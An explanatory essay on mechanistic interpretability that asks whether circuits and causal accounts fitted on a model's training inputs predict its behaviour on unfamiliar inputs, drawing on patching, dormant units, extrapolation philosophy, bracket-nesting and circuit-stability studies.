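# Does Understanding a Model's Mechanism on Its Training Inputs Predict Its Behavior Off Distribution?

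## What does it mean to understand a mechanism and to predict behavior off distribution?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers reverse-engineer a network in the hope of producing a *mechanistic account*, a description of which internal parts compute what and how this leads to the network's outputs.

Researchers study a model's mechanisms partly to predict its behavior. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that users can type far more prompts into a language model than anyone could test. A way to predict how the model will behave on untested prompts would therefore be very useful. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, that this kind of work might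 one day help people anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. But researchers mostly derive their accounts of mechanisms by watching a model handle familiar inputs, and it is not obvious that these accounts support predictions about unfamiliar inputs, which are the predictions people most want.

### Weights, activations and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on the training examples are close to the desired ones, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. The numbers that the units produce are the *activations*, which change with every input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance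 of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program. In that analogy, the activations are the contents of memory while the program runs.

A network's weights determine what it will do on every possible input, so someone who fully understood the weights could predict its behavior on any of them. Elhage and colleagues read algorithms directly from the weights, but only in very small models with at most two layers and without some of the usual components. In larger models, most methods record or alter activations, which exist only for inputs that someone has run.

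Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe each position in the text as having a running total, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds its own result to (GPT-3 had 96 layers). Each layer contains *attention heads*, which pick out earlier positions and copy information from them. A head calculates where to read from separately from what to copy. Each layer also contains a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, the *logit*, for every token that could come next.

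A model's *training distribution* is the kinds of input it saw in training and how often it saw each. An input is *off distribution* if inputs like it were very rare or absent in training. Nobody can draw this boundary sharply for a model trained on a large share of the internet. As a working definition, Huang and colleagues count prompts as familiar if they are filled with values that are common in the training text, and count altered prompts as shifted if the model's accuracy falls on them.

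### How researchers build a mechanistic account

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set a fairly demanding standard for mechanistic explanations. An explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, and refer to things really present in the network. It must also trace a causal chain step by step, not just a correlation, and yield predictions that could turn out false.

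The work often starts with a guess about the algorithm. In PriceTag, one of the tasks that Huang and colleagues study, the model gets a price range and an item's price and must answer whether the price falls inside the range. The obvious algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers yes if both are true. The researcher then has to find where the network stores the result of each check. This search can be automated. Huang and colleagues use distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in a layer's activations that behave as the result of a check should.

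The researcher then tests the guess with *activation patching*, replacing an internal value with the value it took on another input and checking the output. Suppose the range is 3 to 9 dollars, and the model answers yes for an item at 5 dollars and no for one at 12. Both prices are above the lower bound, but only the 5-dollar price is below the upper bound. The researcher reruns the 5-dollar prompt with some activations replaced by those from the 12-dollar run. If the guess is right, replacing the supposed "above the lower bound" activations should leave the answer at yes, and replacing the supposed "below the upper bound" activations should change it to no. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the proposed algorithm agree.

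Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying activations from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt shows which parts suffice to restore a behavior, while copying the other way shows which parts the behavior needs. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behavior, breaking one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who looks only for necessary parts will miss both. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when the usual head fails.

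*Ablation* removes or neutralizes a part instead of giving it another specific value. The crudest version sets the part's activations to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so this can push the rest of the model into states it never normally reaches. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore favor replacing the activations with their average over a set of inputs, or with values from another input, which is activation patching.

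With these tools researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out one task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, define the *faithfulness* of a circuit C in a network N as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap in logits between the answer that fits the original input and the answer that fits the altered one, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. If the gap is 5 for the whole network, 1 with everything ablated and 4 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 3/4. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole network's gap.

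### Faithful on which inputs?

Each of these tests requires someone to choose a set of inputs, and that choice affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian locates the parts that respond to the language. Each comparison misses the parts that carry what its two prompts have in common.

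Now suppose a team looks for the circuit using only English sentences. Some part of the model encodes the language of the text, so its activation is the same for every sentence. Patching that activation from one sentence into another changes nothing, and neither does ablating it to its average. The team can therefore leave this part out of the circuit and still get a perfect score. That score is correct for English sentences, but it doesn't measure how well the circuit works on Italian ones, where the omitted part takes a different value and may change the answer.

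So faithfulness is always relative to a stated set of inputs. It also depends on how the researcher runs the test. Miller and colleagues re-tested several published circuits and found that seemingly minor choices, such as ablating single connections instead of whole heads, changed the scores a great deal. Mueller and colleagues even say that the altered input largely defines the task.

Under the stricter theoretical standard in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a high-level algorithm is a true abstraction of a network only if the two match for every input and every corresponding intervention. If an algorithm met this standard, we could deduce the network's off-distribution behavior from it. But nobody can check every input to a language model, so researchers test a sample, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) accordingly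 defines interchange intervention accuracy relative to a probability distribution. A perfect result on samples from the training distribution therefore doesn't establish that the algorithm meets the stricter standard.

### Kinds of shift

"Off distribution" covers very different kinds of change, and a mechanistic account might predict behavior well under some and poorly under others. The price task can illustrate five kinds.

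| Kind of shift | What changes | In the price task |
|---|---|---|
| New surface form | Wording, notation or format; the problem stays the same | Lira signs replace dollar signs |
| Rare values | The quantities or names in the problem take values that training seldom or never supplied | The item costs 48,316.07 dollars |
| Longer inputs | The same rule applies to more material | The prompt has forty items to check instead of one |
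| Broken correlation | A cue that went along with the right answer in training stops doing so | Cheap items nearly always fell inside the range in training, and now they don't |
| Adversarial choice | Someone searches for an input that makes the model fail | An attacker tries thousands of prices and phrasings until one draws a wrong answer |

The lira signs come from Huang and colleagues. They reason that a model with a systematic solution should keep answering correctly when only irrelevant background changes, so a failure suggests that the solution was less systematic than it looked.

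*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) divides rare values into those that appear only a few times in training and those that never appear. A model may handle an unfamiliar value with the same mechanism it uses for familiar ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a copying task with tokens from four frequency bands, from common to rare. Their search algorithm returned a different circuit for each band, with larger circuits for the rare tokens, but these circuits were apparently different subsets of the parts behind one computation. Connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and a core common to most bands recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers did not look for differences at finer levels, such as features inside a single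 head.

Image classifiers provide the standard examples of broken correlation. *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity photographs, has very few blond men, so a classifier trained on it to recognize blond hair typically learns to use gender as a cue and then does badly on blond men. Real shifts often combine a broken correlation with a new surface form. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses both CelebA and a medical example in which a model trains on tissue images from three hospitals and is tested on images from a fourth. This looks like a new surface form because the tissue is the same and only the preparation differs, but it is also a broken correlation if the model relied on quirks of how the first three hospitals stained their slides.

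Unlike the other shifts, adversarial choice cannot be described without looking at the model, because the attacker's input depends on the model's weak points. An account that holds for 99.9 percent of unfamiliar inputs would be excellent for most purposes but of little use against an attacker, who is looking for the other 0.1 percent.

### Kinds of prediction

Predictions also differ in when they are made. An *advance forecast* is a prediction that a researcher makes without running the model on the new input. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs this kind, because most of the inputs don't exist yet. A *run-time check* is a prediction that the researcher makes by reading the model's internals while it processes the new input. It can stop a bad answer before the answer does harm, but it isn't possible until the input arrives.

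The word "predict" in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper refers to run-time checks. One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, predicts only whether the model's answer to a new prompt is correct, after the model has given it. The researcher runs the model on the new prompt, extracts the activations that carry the key variables, and inserts them into runs on familiar prompts. If these runs produce the same answer, the model has probably used its usual solution, and the method rates the answer as likely to be correct.

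Explaining a model's failure after it has happened proves the least. A researcher can patch and ablate on the failing input until they find the cause, and this may well help to repair the model. But the researcher has now studied the new input, so finding the cause is little evidence of what the earlier account would have implied. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction between an explanation's *accuracy*, its fit to the data available when it was devised, and its *fruitfulness*, its success on later data.

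Predicting behavior can also mean two different things: predicting what the model will output, or only whether the output will be correct. In a yes-or-no task like PriceTag, these are equivalent because a wrong answer can only be the other answer. In open-ended text, someone who knows only that the model will probably err can't tell whether it will misspell a name or delete a file. Someone who can predict the exact output, however, can also predict whether it will be correct, provided they know the right answer. Correctly predicting a mistake still counts as a success for the account that predicted it. The two kinds of prediction are easy to confuse because, as Huang and colleagues note, researchers commonly assume that a model generalizes if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm.

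Suppose researchers have a complete account of a model on its training distribution. It covers every part that affects the output on any training input, and every patch and ablation on those inputs has the result the account implies. This is generous, since many published circuits fail strict tests even on their own task, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note. Now the model is about to receive an input that differs in one of the five ways above. Does the account justify predicting the output, or at least whether it will be correct, in advance? Or does it only identify which activations to read once the input has arrived? For PriceTag, the researchers would know both comparisons and where each one happens when prices are in dollars, and would have to decide how much of that to rely on for a prompt in lira.

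## Why might an account that fits every training input fail on a new one?

If we use the PriceTag account to predict how the model handles a prompt in lira, we are assuming that the model compares lira prices with the same mechanism it uses for dollars. There are good reasons to think it would.

### The case for carrying an account over

The simplest reason to expect an account to hold on new inputs is that the weights stay the same. A researcher who goes from dollar prompts to lira prompts is still studying the same network, whereas a biologist who goes from mice to humans is studying a different body. If a head copies the upper bound because its weights direct it to the number after "and", it will still have those weights when the currency sign changes.

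A causal account also contains information that a record of behavior lacks. A model could answer ten thousand PriceTag prompts correctly by comparing numbers, or by a rule of thumb that happens to work on those prompts. Researchers can often tell which by using activation patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, argues that accurate prediction in new situations is difficult, and perhaps impossible, without understanding the internals. Under its definition, someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. If we take the predictive half of that definition strictly, an account that fails off distribution never amounted to understanding. But we would still need a way to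 tell beforehand which accounts will fail.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task in which a child sees two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces. The child has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm compares the pictures within each pair, then compares the two results. A child who uses it, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should also manage shapes and arrows without new training, because only the first step, taking in the pictures, has changed. Earlier work by Geiger and others found this algorithm in a neural network that had learned the task, but only after they rotated the coordinates of its activations.

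Geiger and colleagues also suggest why a network might learn such an algorithm. People like to describe tasks with short, general procedures, and a system that learns well from limited data may settle on much the same ones, because a short general rule replaces many memorized cases. Huang and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they treat a model's use of its usual solution as a sign that its answer is correct.

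Olah (2023) draws an analogy to the ideal gas law in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay on the field's long-term goals. The law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and then it fails completely. Predicting that failure requires a finer-grained theory. On this view, a mechanistic account should be most useful where trends in behavior stop holding.

Olah hopes for more than that. For safety, people want claims such as "a model will never lie", but machine learning usually measures average performance over a distribution. If researchers had a complete list of a network's features (the properties of the input that it represents internally), they might be able to use it to say something about all of the model's behavior. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more modest version, sometimes called *enumerative safety*. If a team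 could identify every component and found none related to bioweapons, it could predict that the model probably can't explain how to make one, even with only a rough understanding of each component.

To claim that a model lacks a component, a team needs a complete inventory, since one overlooked component could make the claim false. But a team that builds its inventory by recording activations on ordinary text will find only the components that ordinary text activates.

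### What the inference takes for granted

Say that an account matches a network on every training input, and a researcher concludes that it will also predict the output on a new one. This inference depends on four premises:

1. Each part keeps behaving as described when it receives values outside the range it received in training.
2. No *dormant component*, meaning a part with no visible effect on training inputs, starts to affect the output.
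3. The new input engages the same mechanism.
4. Small errors in the account stay small.

An account's perfect fit on training inputs doesn't guarantee that it will fit a new one. We can see this in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network with two units

A *ReLU* is a common type of unit that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two of them that computes

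f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 10)

and suppose that every input in training lay between 0 and 10. In that range x − 10 is never positive, so the second unit always gives 0 and the network outputs exactly x. A researcher who studies it will reasonably conclude that "it outputs x".

This account passes the usual tests. The second unit is zero on every training input, so nothing changes when it is set to zero, replaced with its average over those inputs, or patched with its value from another training input. A circuit that consists of the first unit alone has a perfect faithfulness score of 1.

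| Input x | First unit | Second unit | Actual output | Output according to the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

When x exceeds 10, the second unit switches on and the output becomes x − 2(x − 10) = 20 − x. At x = 15, the network outputs 5, whereas the account implies 15.

A reader can predict this from the weights without running the network on 15. The −10 inside the second unit means that it switches on just past 10. From there, each increase of 1 in the input adds 1 through the first unit and, because of the −2 in front of the second, subtracts 2 through that unit, so the output falls.

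The training activations, however, contain only zeros for the second unit. Those zeros would be the same if the −2 were a +7, or if the unit switched on at 1,000 instead of 10, so no analysis of them could arrive at the answer 5.

A more suspicious researcher could learn somewhat more by recording x − 10 *before* the ReLU. This value would rise towards zero as x approaches 10, a sign that the unit is about to switch on, though it wouldn't show what the unit will do then. To find that out, the researcher could force the unit to output 1 and see the network's output drop by 2. But no training input makes the unit output 1, and Geiger and colleagues note that swap tests are limited to values that actual inputs produce. Researchers usually have good reason to stay within that range, but they would have to leave it to find this unit's effect.

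Training does not necessarily remove such units or make them harmless. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change to it would affect the error on the training examples. For a ReLU that is off on every example, that effect is zero, so the −2 stays. Some training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would gradually move it toward zero. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper on the study of training, reports a related case in which selectivity in a network's units turned out to be a remnant of early training rather than a guide to how the finished model works.

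In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare this problem to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Two networks can likewise be indistinguishable under every test that uses training inputs. This also happens in networks that are trained rather than written by hand. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules fit the familiar inputs perfectly but differed on unfamiliar ones.

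### Failures without a dormant component

An account can also fail when every part of the model was active during training. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses the example of small ReLU networks trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. A ReLU network approximates the curve with connected straight segments, and it extends the last segment indefinitely beyond the training range. If that segment runs from 4 at x = 2 to 9 at x = 3, its slope is 5, so at x = 10 the network outputs 44 instead of 100. "It squares its input" describes the network very well between −3 and 3 but fails at 10, where "it joins up straight segments" still holds. The network also shows no sign of the error at 10, because it is still using the mechanism it used in training.

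The premise that the new input engages the same mechanism is harder to check. In the arrows example, the child must first register "up" and "down" in a form that the comparison step can use. A model given a lira price must likewise convert it into the same internal quantity it uses for dollar prices, or the comparisons won't give meaningful results. Geiger and colleagues worry that an intermediate variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. More powerful search methods make this more likely because they can fit the quirks of their sample.

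Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task counts as implemented by every network that solves it. The mappings in the proof are very contrived, and researchers don't normally use anything like them. But ordinary searches can also turn up several accounts that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior with no error, and several different algorithms with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. If two such algorithms give different outputs for a new input, at most one of them can be right, and researchers can't tell which from their scores, because both are perfect.

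So "the model has learned the correct algorithm" can mean quite different things. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the claim supports predictions only if the algorithm runs on variables that are native to how the network works, so that the network can handle an open-ended range of inputs in the same way. They see the common restriction to linear mappings as a partial safeguard, since information that a linear mapping can extract is probably easy for later layers to use. This seems sensible, but it's a rule of thumb, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

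Ablation can also give a misleading picture of a part's role. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare it with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts the birds' song immediately, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from the shock to downstream circuits. In transformers, later parts such as backup heads can compensate for an ablated head, but how much they do so varies by input. A head that seemed unimportant on dollar prompts might therefore matter a great deal on lira prompts, where no other part compensates for it. According to Joshi and colleagues, if changing some activations changes whether a model refuses harmful requests, that supports a claim about the tested conditions. It doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal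 mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Finally, small errors can grow. A mechanistic account's score is an average over chosen inputs and interventions, as Asiaee makes explicit in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), so it can hide a total failure on rare cases. An account of PriceTag that is wrong only on five-digit prices will score almost perfectly where such prices are rare, but it might score zero on a batch of prompts about cars. Errors can also grow with the size of the input. An account that puts a weight at 1 when it is really 1.01 is off by 0.1 at x = 10 and by 10 at x = 1,000.

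### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of biology have argued for years about a very similar problem, that of when a causal finding in one population carries over to another, for example from rats to humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses it at length in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

The crudest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that under this policy, the less we know about the two populations, the more freely we may extrapolate, because we are aware of fewer differences between them. Trusting an account of a neural network until someone happens to find a failure has the same defect.

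Checking that the relevant mechanism is the same in both populations is the obvious improvement, but it leads to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. Khosrowi (2019) summarizes the problem in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose that X causes Y by way of Z in population A, and we want to know whether X also causes Y in population B. We could check whether X causes Z and Z causes Y in B. But once we've established that, we already know that X causes Y in B without using any evidence from A.

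Steel proposes *comparative process tracing* as a solution. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they can study. They then compare that population with the target population only at the stages where an important difference is likely, preferably at a late bottleneck, which is a stage near the outcome through which every effect has to pass. Any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

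Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mold. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease. A trial that fed people aflatoxins would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Aflatoxins also produced the same characteristic kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore tell that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a human being.

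For a neural network, the training inputs correspond to the rats and the new input to the humans. (*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) addresses the related question of whether a mechanism found in one model carries over to others.) In PriceTag, the bottleneck would be the results of the two comparisons because, according to the account, the prices can affect the answer only through them. A researcher could run the model on the lira prompt and examine only the activations that represent those results. Counterfactual simulation does roughly this.

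Once the model has run on a new input, there is no need to predict its output, but the researcher may still not know whether that output is *correct*. Evidence that the model made its usual two comparisons bears on this, so run-time checks of correctness avoid the circularity in much the way Steel intended.

The problem is harder to avoid when forecasting in advance. Khosrowi distinguishes between explaining an effect that has already appeared in the target population and predicting one that hasn't. The aflatoxin research is the first kind, because people had already eaten the poison and some already had cancer. An economist predicting a new policy's effects has no late stages to examine, because nobody has tried the policy there. Khosrowi concludes that comparative process tracing doesn't help with such predictions as long as economists stick to the statistical data they prefer, and suggests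 that they also consider qualitative evidence. Someone forecasting a model's behavior on an input that nobody has run likewise has no activations to examine.

But that person does have the weights, and researchers in biology and economics have nothing quite like them. In the two-unit network, the weights showed what the second unit would do at 15 without any activations from that input. Reading them gave the output for every input above 10 at once, which is more than calculating f(15) by hand would give. A skeptic could still fairly object that studying the training inputs contributed nothing to this result, since "it outputs x" was no help above 10.

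Nobody can yet read a large language model this way. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have used mechanistic analysis to prove bounds on a model's accuracy, but the model was a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, and even that was very difficult. Steel's advice to look where differences are likely might reduce the work. A researcher could list the parts that were idle throughout training or that the new inputs would push outside their usual range, rather than try to understand all the weights. The researcher could then work out from the weights what would switch those parts on and how they would then affect the output.

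## Do simplified descriptions and circuits stay accurate when the inputs change?

Large models have too many weights for anyone to read, so researchers usually simplify a model before they interpret it. They compress its activations into a few dimensions they can plot, or discard everything outside a circuit, and then explain what remains. The explanation supports predictions about the whole model only if the simplified version behaves like the original. Researchers can check this by running both versions on the same new inputs and counting how often the outputs agree.

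### Nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, made this comparison for several kinds of unfamiliar input. They trained small transformers to predict each next bracket in strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. They scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. To predict the right type, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

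These transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and plots of their activations suggested an algorithm with two steps. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer's head then finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After {(), for example, the depth is back to 1 and the latest opening bracket at that depth is {, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be }.

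A head compares a list of numbers from the current position, the *query*, with a list from each position it could read from, the *key*. The better a position's key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified this process in the second layer's head. One version used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings varied most, and kept only the first few of the 32 dimensions. Another sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the center of its cluster. They also tried making the head read only from the best match instead of spreading its attention over several positions.

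A four-dimensional version of the model reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training with other bracket types. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the four-dimensional version often gave a different answer, as did a version simplified by clustering. A researcher who relied on either version would have predicted many mistakes that the original didn't make.

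The researchers also tested strings with more than ten levels of nesting, where the original model got about 75 percent of closing brackets right. An eight-dimensional version did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, which the original often handled correctly. The version with all-or-nothing attention had closely matched the original on both old and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate on these deeper strings. There, the original's attention head often gave the right bracket the most attention but still failed because it gave too much to the wrong ones. All-or-nothing attention removes this source of error. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input and differ from it on another.

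### Why simplification discards what the model needs later

SVD ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may not reflect how much the model depends on them. Suppose one coordinate of the keys is 10 at even depths and −10 at odd depths, while another runs from −1 to 1 and separates depth 3 from depths 5 and 7. The first coordinate accounts for at least 99 percent of the variance. Keeping only that coordinate gives an excellent approximation by the usual measure, but it gives depths 3 and 5 the same key.

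Friedman and colleagues found that the leading dimensions clearly showed whether the nesting depth was odd or even. When the simplified heads read from the wrong place, they tended to be off by an even number of levels. Knowing odd from even may be enough on short, simple strings, which have few other brackets that a head could attend to by mistake. How strongly a network represents a feature also depends on factors such as how common the feature was in training and how hard it is to compute. Features that matter mainly for rare inputs can therefore be weak, and simplification removes weak features first. As with dormant components, removing them makes no visible difference on familiar inputs, but the model may be using these features even on those inputs.

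New nesting patterns are common even within the training distribution. There are about 9.7 million ways to nest 15 pairs of brackets, so a fresh string from that distribution will almost always have a pattern the model has never seen. Friedman and colleagues report in an appendix that such strings gave nearly the same results as their longer strings with new patterns. The strings with familiar patterns were unusually short, with none longer than 30 tokens. The four-dimensional version therefore failed on ordinary inputs and passed only on an easy subset of them. I would treat this part of the experiment as a warning about narrow test sets. The results on deeper strings are better evidence about off-distribution behavior, since the training strings never went beyond ten levels of nesting.

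### Computer code

The same researchers then trained four-layer transformers with four heads per layer to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time with SVD and measured how often the simplified model's prediction matched the original's when the original was correct. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. It was not visibly lower on Java with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

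The gap was small when the model was predicting spaces and Java keywords, which are often easy to predict from nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and words that had already appeared in the function. One head that stood out on these repeated words appeared to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. When the researchers reduced this head from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75 percent of predictions in Java and on as few as 61 percent in the other languages. The original was therefore better at copying in unfamiliar languages than its simplified version suggested. But 75 percent agreement is already poor, so a careful researcher would have had some warning from the Java results alone.

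The simplified versions stayed faithful under some shifts. In another task, models translated commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. Training had shown the verb "jump" only on its own, but the simplified versions were as faithful as before when it appeared in new combinations. Earlier work had found that models that handle these combinations correctly represent "jump" much like other verbs, which would explain why a description fitted to those verbs also covers it. Longer commands produced a small gap.

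### Neurons that seem to change their meaning

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had found a similar problem a few years earlier in BERT, a language model from 2018. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they did this with several collections of text and found a different pattern in each for neuron 221. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

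The researchers labeled the top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. They also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, but of only 1.9 percent in all four. Even 1.9 percent is far more than chance would produce, so BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, though far fewer than results from a single collection would indicate.

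Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. People are also good at seeing patterns, and the annotators sometimes found them in randomly chosen sentences. The study provides weaker evidence than patching because nobody changed the neurons to see what they did. But BERT learned from Wikipedia and novels, so a neuron's apparent meaning could change even between kinds of text well within its training distribution.

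### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

A circuit also leaves out whole parts and connections of the model. If a search returns different circuits for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, that does not necessarily mean the model has switched mechanisms. In a study of token frequency by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the circuits for common and rare tokens looked different but apparently belonged to one computation.

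They extracted 75 circuits from five models, running three searches for each combination of model and token set. Circuits for different frequency bands shared between 37 and 76 percent of their combined connections, depending on the model, which is only slightly less than the 39 to 79 percent shared by circuits from repeated searches within the same band. The overlap figures are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between bands. When they added the connections found for only one band to the core common to all bands, the gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on that band. In all but the smallest model, copying activations between prompts from different bands also transferred the answer at least 94 percent of the time.

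To check that their test could detect a difference, the researchers built a case where they knew one existed. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. In this case, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, 94 to 99 percent of the benefit carried over between bands, consistent with the main result.

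This suggests that mechanisms can carry over to rare values, but a single circuit may not capture enough of the mechanism to do so. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92 percent accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on common tokens were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones, even though the model itself did well on both. The search on common tokens had apparently dropped connections that those easier inputs didn't need but the rarer ones did. A lenient test can hide such losses. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, and this rule raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

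Larger changes to the prompt reduce a circuit's faithfulness more. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four standard tasks and looked for a separate circuit for each variant in three language models. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did both circuits remain faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. One task describes objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

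Rai and colleagues take such failures as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. This is quite plausible for the seven pairs that failed in both directions. One-way failures are harder to interpret, because the frequency experiment produced a similar imbalance with what seems to be one mechanism. Under either interpretation, though, the first-object circuit would be an unreliable basis for predicting answers about the eighth object.

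Some researchers search for a circuit's worst-case inputs rather than relying only on average scores. But very bad scores on single prompts can be misleading, because faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the whole network's effect. If that effect is only 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the circuit changes the score by 5. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats such extreme scores as artifacts of the metric rather than major defects in the circuit.

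### Circuits with a guarantee

If small changes in the data can produce a different circuit, one response is to keep only the components that the search finds repeatedly. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mathematical guarantee. To find the circuit for a class such as "African crocodile" in an image classifier, the method starts with 50 photographs of that class. It deletes each photograph with probability 0.6, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the results show that the search would select it in more than 95 percent of such runs. If the results are too divided to show this, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

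The guarantee says that the vote on a certified component would still go the same way after up to r changes to the original set of photographs, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here τ is the required share of votes, p is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r = 1. Adding one photograph to the 50, or removing or replacing one of them, would leave the certified parts in the circuit. This holds with 99.9 percent confidence rather than certainty, because the researchers estimate the votes from a finite number of runs. For the language model GPT-2, they used 100 prompts per task and reached values of r between 8 and 59. To get 59, they deleted each prompt with probability 0.99, so a typical run used about one prompt.

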